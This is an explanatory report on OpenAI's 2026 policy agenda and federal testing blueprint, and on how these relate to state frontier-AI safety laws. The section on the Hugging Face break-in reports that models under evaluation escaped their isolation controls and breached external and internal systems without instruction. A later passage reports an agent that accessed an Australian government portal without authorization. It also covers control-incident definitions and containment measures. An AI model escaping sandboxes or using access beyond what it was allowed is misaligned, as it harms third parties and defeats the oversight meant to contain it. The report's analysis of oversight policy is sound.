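# OpenAI's public policy agenda of 2026

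## What is the agenda, and where did it come from?

OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, published its public policy agenda on its website on June 3. The document, roughly 2,000 words long, sets out which laws and public programs the company supports on AI safety, young people, education, work, deepfakes and data centers. Nearly all of it concerns the United States.

OpenAI labels the page "Global Affairs", the name of its team that deals with governments. Chris Lehane, a veteran of political campaigns, runs that team as chief global affairs officer. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, calls him the company's top lobbyist and reports that in September he gained three new people for state policy alone. One had been a chief of staff in the Obama administration, and another had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. OpenAI also keeps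 a standing page, *Our approach to public policy*, that lists the agenda's principles and policy areas in a line each.

### Five principles and six policy areas

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The agenda opens with this mission and five principles. Democratization means resisting AI's potential to concentrate power in a few hands. Empowerment is the belief that AI can help everyone reach their goals, and universal prosperity is the hope of a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. Resilience means working with other companies, governments and society on new risks from AI. Adaptability means being ready to change positions as the company learns more.

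All five principles come from *Our principles*, an April 26 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026). The agenda repeats his opening lines almost word for word but leaves out his explanations, which contained most of the substance. Altman wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI on their own, and that governments may need to consider new economic models. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also wrote that two of the principles could conflict, since OpenAI might have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. The agenda lists five aims that hardly anyone would oppose and does not mention that they can conflict.

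The six policy areas follow:

- Frontier model safety, security and accountability: OpenAI wants states to align their safety laws for the most capable AI models, Congress to turn them into a national framework, and a federal body to test those models.
- Youth safety: it supports legal requirements for age checks that protect privacy, parental controls, regular risk assessments and independent audits.
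- Education and AI literacy: it supports investment in teacher training, AI literacy, broadband and devices, with educators setting the pace at which schools adopt AI.
- Workforce and economic transition: it wants more training, regional AI hubs and help for small businesses, and it mentions larger ideas such as portable benefits and public wealth funds.
- Deepfakes and content provenance: AI tools would have to attach signals of origin to the audio and video they generate, and the law would protect people against harmful imitations of their voice or likeness.
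- AI infrastructure and energy: data centers would have to pay the electricity costs they cause and be open about their use of water and power.

The page's summary also names global standards, which have no section of their own but get a few sentences under frontier safety. OpenAI supports the US government taking a leading role in setting common international standards. It says it was the first US company to sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and among the first to enter voluntary agreements with the American and British government bodies that test AI models. It also suggests that policymakers begin to consider bigger ideas, including international governance bodies that would help countries coordinate on frontier AI risks, safeguards and security incidents.

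### Frontier models, state laws and federal laws

The first policy area deals with frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. OpenAI treats these models as a national security matter because they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test them. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

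In the United States, a state's laws apply within that state, while laws passed by Congress apply nationwide. But an AI developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so a rule in one large state can change what the company does in all of them. Lehane's team uses this effect in an approach he calls "reverse federalism". As Curi describes it, large states adopt similar rules and so create a national standard in practice, while Congress fails to pass one.

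A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A draft House bill from the same week as the agenda would let federal law displace state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In the agenda, OpenAI supports preemption only if a comprehensive federal framework is in place, and only for state laws aimed at the same frontier safety risks as that framework. State rules on children or electricity would remain in force, which is why OpenAI addresses some of its requests to Congress and others to the states.

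### Requests, descriptions and promises

The agenda mixes three kinds of statement, often within a paragraph, and a quick reader can easily take one for another.

Most of the text consists of requests to governments. OpenAI asks Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, lawmakers to make it a crime to distribute AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, and state utility commissions to create large load tariffs, which are special electricity terms that make very large customers pay the costs they cause.

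Other passages describe what OpenAI already does, or what it believes about itself. It offers ChatGPT for free, and every site of Stargate, its data center program, has its own community plan. The company also writes that as many women as men use its tools, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. The agenda gives no data to support these statements about users.

The agenda contains few promises about OpenAI's own conduct. In the clearest, OpenAI commits to "paying our own way" on energy so that its operations do not raise electricity prices. OpenAI also says it is committed to making its technology freely and safely accessible, and to working with policymakers on a more ambitious economic program. Those two commitments would be hard to check because they have no date or measure.

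Supporting a rule for the whole industry is different from following it before it becomes law. OpenAI calls independent audits essential to youth safety and wants legislation to provide for oversight and enforcement, but it does not promise in the agenda to commission such an audit before a law requires one. Its support is still a real political position, and the rule may burden the company if it passes.

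None of these statements legally binds OpenAI. A request to Congress has no legal force until Congress acts on it, and describing a practice does not oblige OpenAI to continue it. Even the energy promise is a sentence on the company's website, with no counterparty, penalty or outside body to check it. OpenAI can change the page whenever it likes, and says it expects its priorities to "continue to evolve".

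The energy passage does offer a remedy for this weakness. Directly after the promise, OpenAI supports requiring utility commissions to create the tariffs. If a state commission did so, data centers in that state would have to pay whether or not their owners had promised to. Until then, households near a new site must rely on the company's promise.

### The first week of June

OpenAI published the agenda in the same week as three other policy documents. On June 1 it had stated, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that no outside political group speaks for it. Its federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated June 2 and details the frontier safety part of the agenda. The same day, OpenAI called for an international institute on AI safety for young people, in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026).

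The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, or presidential instruction to federal agencies, is also dated June 2. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft House bill. Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the blueprint provision by provision. The institute dates the blueprint a day after the executive order, although both documents are dated June 2, probably because OpenAI's web post releasing the blueprint, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is from June 3.

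The agenda came out on the same day as a much more detailed paper on frontier safety. In the institute's reading, Washington was looking for a federal approach at the time. This timing helps to explain why frontier safety comes first in the agenda. Less than five months earlier, Lehane had ordered his priorities quite differently.

### The January proposals for candidates

In January 2026, Lehane published "A Fair Chance Agenda for 2026", a set of proposals for candidates in that November's midterm elections, in *Special Edition*, an issue of his team's newsletter. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, dates the agenda to January 19 and judged that it went further than many other AI companies had been willing to go in public. Lehane wrote that he was sharing the ideas in his personal capacity with candidates who had asked him what an AI agenda should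 look like. He proposed a "third path" between "accelerationists", who trust the market to sort everything out, and "doomers", who in his telling want a small elite to control the technology.

There were six ideas. Every American would have guaranteed access to a baseline level of AI before 2030. The country would set a national goal for a "participation economy", with a target income of $147,000, about what Lehane thought a secure middle-class life costs. Developers of frontier models would help fund training and shared prosperity, and Lehane invited readers to imagine a new kind of corporation in which the public holds a stake of roughly a third. Companies would have to verify users' ages, and children would get no companion bots (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). The country would invest massively in energy and data centers. Finally, laws would make it easier for families to use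 AI for their health.

In January, Lehane proposed bolder economic measures than OpenAI did in June, but almost nothing on catastrophic risk. His closest proposal was a "single national overall AI safety standard", which he mentioned under children's safety. The June agenda left out the one-third public stake, had no section on health care, and included public wealth funds only in a list of ideas for later. OpenAI asked for safeguards against manipulative or deceptive interactions instead of a ban on companion bots for children. Lehane had wanted AI infrastructure to lower people's electricity costs, but OpenAI promised only that its operations would not raise prices. Some of these differences are normal between a personal essay and a company's official position. But the January essay shows which themes Lehane thought would win votes, and most of them (children, jobs, schools, power bills)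 are also in the June agenda.

### The campaign after the midterms

Two days before the midterm elections of November 3, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI would start a new policy and publicity campaign as soon as voting ended. Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged". The campaign would begin in the lame-duck session, when the old Congress still meets before newly elected members take office in January, and was aimed partly at possible 2028 presidential candidates.

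VandeHei and Allen list four parts of the agenda. The first is mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems, which OpenAI calls "speed limits". These safeguards build on proposals the company made on September 21 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The second part covers data centers, which OpenAI now wanted people to call "AI compute campuses". The company planned model state legislation and new commitments to communities where the centers are located. The third part would support workers through disruption and widen access to training. In the fourth, OpenAI would press the United States to shape global standards.

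VandeHei and Allen do not connect the campaign with the June agenda, but it clearly seems to be a continuation. Both cover frontier safety, data centers and work. Global standards, which got a few sentences in June, became one of four headings. Youth safety and deepfakes are missing from the list, although Lehane returned to the subject of children right away in an essay. Politico published the essay as a memo on November 2, according to *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the company's newsletter ran it two days later as another *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026). In it, Lehane asked presidential hopefuls five questions, about safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China. He also returned to the "third path", this time between those who want no speed limits and a "self-appointed elite".

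The political setting had become harder for OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen had expected Democrats to win the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won the Senate as well, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. OpenAI released its data center commitments on November 5. The company told Bass (2026) that it had planned them before the election results came in (*OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*).

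OpenAI put all of this into new documents and seems to have left the June page largely unchanged. A copy from November 23 has the same date and headings as one from June 23. The wording may have changed slightly, but the company had not added a section on speed limits or global standards.

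## What federal tests does OpenAI want for the most capable AI models?

OpenAI's federal blueprint would require CAISI tests of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. CAISI would recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

### Federal testing in 2026

CAISI still needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to make the center permanent and give it "clear statutory authorities", meaning powers written into law. In mid-October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, were still urging the Trump administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

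Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up another voluntary route for testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, runs the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the arrangement voluntary preclearance. The process is at least partly classified.

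OpenAI welcomed the order as an important step forward, but under its own plan, developers could not refuse the test and a civilian body would run it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and often criticizes OpenAI, strongly agreed with this preference for CAISI over the NSA. He saw it throughout OpenAI's document, he wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

The center seems to have changed its name since June. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* refers to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Broadband Breakfast still used the old name in late November.

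### From building up CAISI to regular assessments

OpenAI wants the government to introduce the new duties gradually, starting with CAISI itself. Congress would pass a law for the center and fund it. The director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another cabinet-level official. CAISI could hire quickly and pay competitively, under rules like those for CHIPS for America, the federal program to support domestic chip manufacturing. Experienced AI researchers could join temporarily. Other agencies would lend CAISI experts and data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because some of this data is secret, CAISI would also get access to classified computing systems that can run frontier models.

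Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through a mandatory CAISI evaluation before public release. OpenAI does not say who would decide when CAISI is ready. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the version the public would get. Because companies often improve models in small steps after release, the rules would set thresholds for when a new version needs a new test. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

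OpenAI puts two limits on this test. CAISI evaluates models and recommends mitigations, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The law would also set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The words "other constraints" could cover almost any reason for a delay. OpenAI does not discuss what happens if the developer causes the delay, for instance by handing over the model late, so Congress would have to define when the evaluation period begins.

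OpenAI also wants periodic independent assessments, because a test before release would miss much of what happens inside a company. Staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. CAISI would write the standards for these assessments and certify outside organizations to carry them out. The assessments would be mandatory for every developer whose models crossed a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which extra duties apply. CAISI could also give grants to assessors, since few organizations can do this work today.

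The assessors' first priority would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, in the extreme case without people. OpenAI sees early signs of RSI in today's systems and writes that it may become the defining problem of frontier safety in the coming decade. Policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. Under the plan, CAISI would work out methods with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners. Developers would share their measurements, certified assessors would check them, and CAISI would tell policymakers whether safeguards were keeping up. The assessors would also examine powerful models in internal use, security, and how well companies monitor their own systems.

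The blueprint also includes an annual audit, which is separate from these assessments. An auditor would check whether a company follows the safety rules, including its own published safety framework, while an assessor would examine the technology and its safeguards. The plan needs both because a company could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

### An invented example: Alder and Birch

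Suppose Congress adopts OpenAI's plan and gives CAISI 60 days for each test. OpenAI proposes a deadline but doesn't specify its length, so the 60 days is invented, as is the rest of this example. Two companies submit new models, Alder and Birch.

CAISI finishes testing Alder on day 45. It finds that the model can give real help to someone with little training who wants to make a biological weapon, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. CAISI recommends that the company fix the safeguards before release. The company may fix them or release Alder unchanged the next day. Either way, it must publish the findings and its response, and it may have to answer in court if people are harmed. OpenAI's plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. As worded, that ban would not cover Alder, because Alder has been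 evaluated, even though it did badly.

CAISI does not know whether Birch is safer than Alder or far more dangerous, because its staff are busy with other models and day 60 passes before they finish testing it. The company may now release Birch without penalty, and it has no complete findings to publish. The blueprint does not require the company to let CAISI finish, though it has some reason to do so because federal agencies could not use the model yet.

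Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a different plan eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan's summary, Anthropic proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Under this plan, the government could keep Alder off the market until the company fixed the safeguards, or reverse the release if the model was already out.

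Birch's release would depend on the rule for unfinished tests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it. If Congress copied that rule, Birch would have to wait until its test was finished. Congress could instead combine a power to block releases with a deadline. Birch would then go on sale after day 60, but the government could still withdraw it if the completed test went badly. OpenAI's plan gives CAISI no power to block a model before release or withdraw it afterward.

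### Should the government be able to stop a release?

OpenAI's main argument against a power to block releases is that no single institution should be the gatekeeper. It wants companies to remain free to show their models to other testers before or alongside CAISI, and does not want the process to discourage them from releasing and improving models step by step. Khan, who criticizes much of the plan, accepts that there is legitimate value in not placing "a single government censor" between a company and its release.

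Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, worries that testing could turn into licensing, so that in practice nobody could release a model without the government's permission. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the executive order's classified process could become a permit system that no law has created. He called OpenAI's plan reasonable, and he sees mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency as the way to keep tests from becoming licenses.

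Mowshowitz finds it hard to argue against a mandatory test that has a time limit and does not by itself block release, and he thinks it would help developers. He admits it is unclear what should follow an alarming result. But if the result were alarming enough, he expects the White House and the security agencies would act with or without explicit authority, and the large developers would understand what was expected of them.

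If he is right, OpenAI's plan does include a kind of block, but an informal one with no criteria, deadline or right of appeal, which is close to what Ball fears. If the government formally blocked a release, the company could at least challenge the decision in court. Informal pressure also depends on who is in office, and an administration that wanted to win a race with China might prefer not to apply any.

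The case for a formal power is strongest for catastrophic risks. Khan considers OpenAI's mix of disclosure and later liability workable for most purposes, but a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack, and a published warning from CAISI does not stop a release. Khan thinks the deadline makes the problem worse because the test has the least force when the agency is most overloaded. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension.

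Letting officials block a release also has drawbacks. They would have to rely on new and disputed test methods, and each false alarm would keep a useful model from doctors, programmers or the people who defend computer networks. They would also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a delay. Still, these are weak arguments for releasing a model automatically before testing is finished. An extension of, say, 30 days would protect companies from endless delay and give CAISI a chance to find the worst problems. OpenAI could accept that change and still oppose licensing.

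### Undefined terms and missing tests

Khan examines what each provision would need in order to work. Khan considers the blueprint one of the first comprehensive frameworks that a frontier developer has given policymakers, and finds some parts nearly ready for use. Congress could base public safety reports on those that large developers already publish, and copy whistleblower protections from existing financial laws. The parts that matter most for testing are much less developed.

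Some of OpenAI's key terms are unclear. Its provisions on evaluations and whistleblowers use "severe risk" without defining it. OpenAI also doesn't precisely define a "critical safety incident", which companies would have to report. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI also leaves open which models count as "the most capable". If Congress set the threshold low, young companies would have to pay for audits and evaluations just as they caught up with the leaders. A high threshold could let dangerous models through.

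Measurement is a harder problem, because redrafting the law would not solve it. There is no agreed way to measure RSI or the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and even the tests for help with weapons are unsettled. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with help from the companies whose models it would measure, partly using their data. Khan sees this as the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark for RSI also defines what counts as dangerous. Even a neutral law could have little effect if the industry had shaped the tests behind it.

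Some industry help is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. Other researchers could then see and challenge the companies' influence, though it would not disappear.

Khan also doubts that the plan needs private assessors. Governments use certified private firms when they have more assessments than they can do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could probably start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they examine, and could work more easily with secret data. Khan accepts that a mix of the two may make sense as the number of models grows.

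All of this depends on CAISI's capacity. The draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, according to Khan. Computing for the tests would be relatively cheap because CAISI would run finished models, not train them. People who understand frontier models are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than CAISI can. Special hiring rules would help CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap. Many of the best candidates would come from the companies that CAISI tests, and OpenAI proposes no cooling-off periods or other rules on conflicts of interest. If Congress passed the mandate but underfunded the center, what happened with Birch would happen with more models.

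Khan's broadest warning is that Congress could override state safety laws before the federal replacement works. The override would take a single vote, but CAISI would need years to build its tests and certify assessors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, less than two months after OpenAI published the blueprint, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target the company. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time and had reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as those of Hugging Face.

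The June proposals would have done little about this. In the blueprint, OpenAI had asked for reports on critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", meaning models already in use. The models that broke into Hugging Face were under internal evaluation. A model in a closed test environment hardly counts as deployed, even if the term includes the "internal deployments" mentioned elsewhere in the blueprint. California's safety law did not cover the incident either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, notes that the incident fell outside existing disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI itself revealed it.

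CAISI's mandatory test has a similar gap. It would take place before public release, but after months of training and internal trials. These models caused the damage during those months, so the test would have come too late even if CAISI had unlimited staff and the power to block a release.

The periodic assessments come closer to addressing the problem, because assessors would look at internal monitoring and at safeguards for powerful models inside the company. OpenAI clearly knew in June that risks could arise before release. But an assessor who visits only now and then could miss a weak sandbox (the closed environment in which a developer tests a model), and the assessments would not require the company to tell anyone when a model gets out. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, so the problem was not limited to one careless laboratory.

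### What OpenAI asked for after July

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state safety law for frontier developers that OpenAI had once opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls. These changes would close much of the gap in the June text. Constantin writes that no other major AI lab had previously called for changes to the law.

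OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, though, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition closely. The definition would not cover a model that tampered with OpenAI's research systems without leaving the company's own network, although that also happened in July. It also would not cover a model that moved money without permission but took no confidential information.

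Federal agencies chose a much wider definition in October. CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. Unauthorized payments and unauthorized messages to outsiders can count. The agencies also define a near miss. If an attacker has tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it. The practices include giving agents as little access as possible, building ways to stop them quickly, and assessing risks before a training run begins. A legislature could use this definition in a binding rule, which would cover far more than OpenAI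 requested.

OpenAI developed its position on notifying victims after another incident. In June, one of its agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing past activity in response to the July break-in, and told the Australian government on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Australia's prime minister criticized both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice. Lehane admitted that the company should have been a lot faster.

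On October 15 Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organizations in Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. He supported reporting rules in law and, eventually, international standards, but he left the deadlines to governments because some want a deep analysis first and others want to hear at once. That is a fair point, but the promise lets OpenAI judge when it is confident enough, which may take its investigators weeks. A law could require a short first notice within a fixed number of days and a full report later.

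OpenAI gave a longer answer in the second part of *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, published on October 21. The paper describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses before strong hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI's June blueprint had placed most duties on frontier developers. In October, OpenAI wanted governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the services that host and run models, the organizations that offer them to customers, and users. It also wanted governments to help modernize cyber defenses and strengthen public institutions.

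The longer list makes sense for cybersecurity, because an intruder needs only one weak system, and many weaknesses are older than modern AI. The paper mentions insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. But the list also spreads responsibility, even though the danger in July began in OpenAI's own test environment and better defenses at other companies would only have limited the damage. To address the source, OpenAI also wants to use lessons from such incidents to improve alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), monitoring and incident response. The paper presents cyber defense as one part of a larger program that builds on the earlier proposals for transparency and testing, with limits on the pace of development to follow.

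Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, the day before to back a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant.

### OpenAI's own changes

OpenAI began changing its own practices without waiting for new laws. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it wrote that it was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. It cited the July incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

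By late September, OpenAI was arguing for controls on training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard a goal for now because each more capable generation of models can behave in new ways. This still goes well beyond the June blueprint, in which the only mandatory government test came at the end of development.

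*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes measures OpenAI had already put in place. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Its research systems use several layers of isolation, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. The company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These measures address the July failure more directly than a CAISI test before release would, but they are company policy, and outsiders can't easily check that staff follow them.

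OpenAI has also started something like the independent assessments it wants Congress to require. On November 16 it signed agreements with four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organizations can receive unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behavior. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI linked the agreements to a promise it made under a White House accord with AI companies.

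Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements' terms also show what a law would have to settle. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

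## Should the states or Congress write the safety rules?

OpenAI wants both to write them, starting with the states. States would pass similar laws, and Congress would then turn the rules those laws share into a national law that overrides state laws on the same risks.

### States first, then Congress

OpenAI adopted this order, its "reverse federalism", out of necessity as much as theory. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described it in May as a backup plan. The tech-friendly federal law the industry wanted had stalled, so Lehane began lobbying state legislatures for safety laws that AI companies could accept. Curi reports that OpenAI influenced the laws in California and New York. When the company tells Congress that a consensus has emerged among the states, it is partly describing the results of its own lobbying. The laws may still be good, but their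 similarity is weak evidence that they work.

The national law would have to include at least what the states already require, such as public safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits. OpenAI would add tests by CAISI and security rules for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also says the law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm.

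OpenAI wants federal rules on frontier safety to be a ceiling, which would stop states from adding stricter rules, as they could under a federal floor. States would still make policy in other fields, including children's safety, AI education, electricity and the environment. State laws on AI at work would presumably survive too, such as the one California passed in September, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people.

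The boundary between federal and state rules is somewhat unclear because OpenAI defines it by "the same frontier safety risks" rather than by particular duties or companies. For instance, California's AB 1864 requires companies that make custom DNA to screen what they sell. It places no duties on AI developers, but it is meant to prevent biological attacks, one of the main risks in OpenAI's federal plan. If Congress used OpenAI's wording, a DNA company could argue in court that federal law had displaced AB 1864, which OpenAI supports. Congress could avoid this by listing the duties of frontier developers that states may no longer regulate.

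### Three laws from one template

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a regulatory model that three states now share. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the Illinois act as an addition to an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the three laws define their terms almost identically but differ in deadlines, audits and paperwork.

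AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all cover "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York originally defined this group by computing power. It switched to revenue when it moved its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

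| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
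| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using models internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. In each state, large developers must also send the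 government confidential summaries of any risk assessments of their internal use of models, normally every three months.

None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be. A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can still punish it for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2% of its annual revenue, and for OpenAI it is a far smaller share.

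Illinois does the most to check what companies report about themselves. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. New York's bill also required a third-party audit at first, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

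The agenda somewhat overstates what the laws share when it lists whistleblower protections as a common feature. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers, but the amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

Because the three laws share a template, they also share its mistakes. All three define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if it results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke such deception and the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. As Constantin notes, California's law did not cover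 the Hugging Face break-in. The other two laws probably would not have covered it either.

### Is one national standard better?

The case for a national standard is strongest for testing. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued in July that states should not manage national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have classified systems and more resources. He is right that a state emergency office cannot easily find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But the three laws require companies to publish, report and, in Illinois, hire an auditor, and none requires state officials to test models. Lehane's argument supports giving the testing to CAISI, but it doesn't support ending the states' requirements to report incidents.

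Lehane's other main argument is that a patchwork of state rules would be hard for regulators to enforce and would take resources away from safety, especially at start-ups. A 2025 opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, raised the prospect of 50 different safety standards and 50 reporting agencies. It also objected that California could in effect dictate AI policy to the rest of the country. Reverse federalism relies on that influence. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market.

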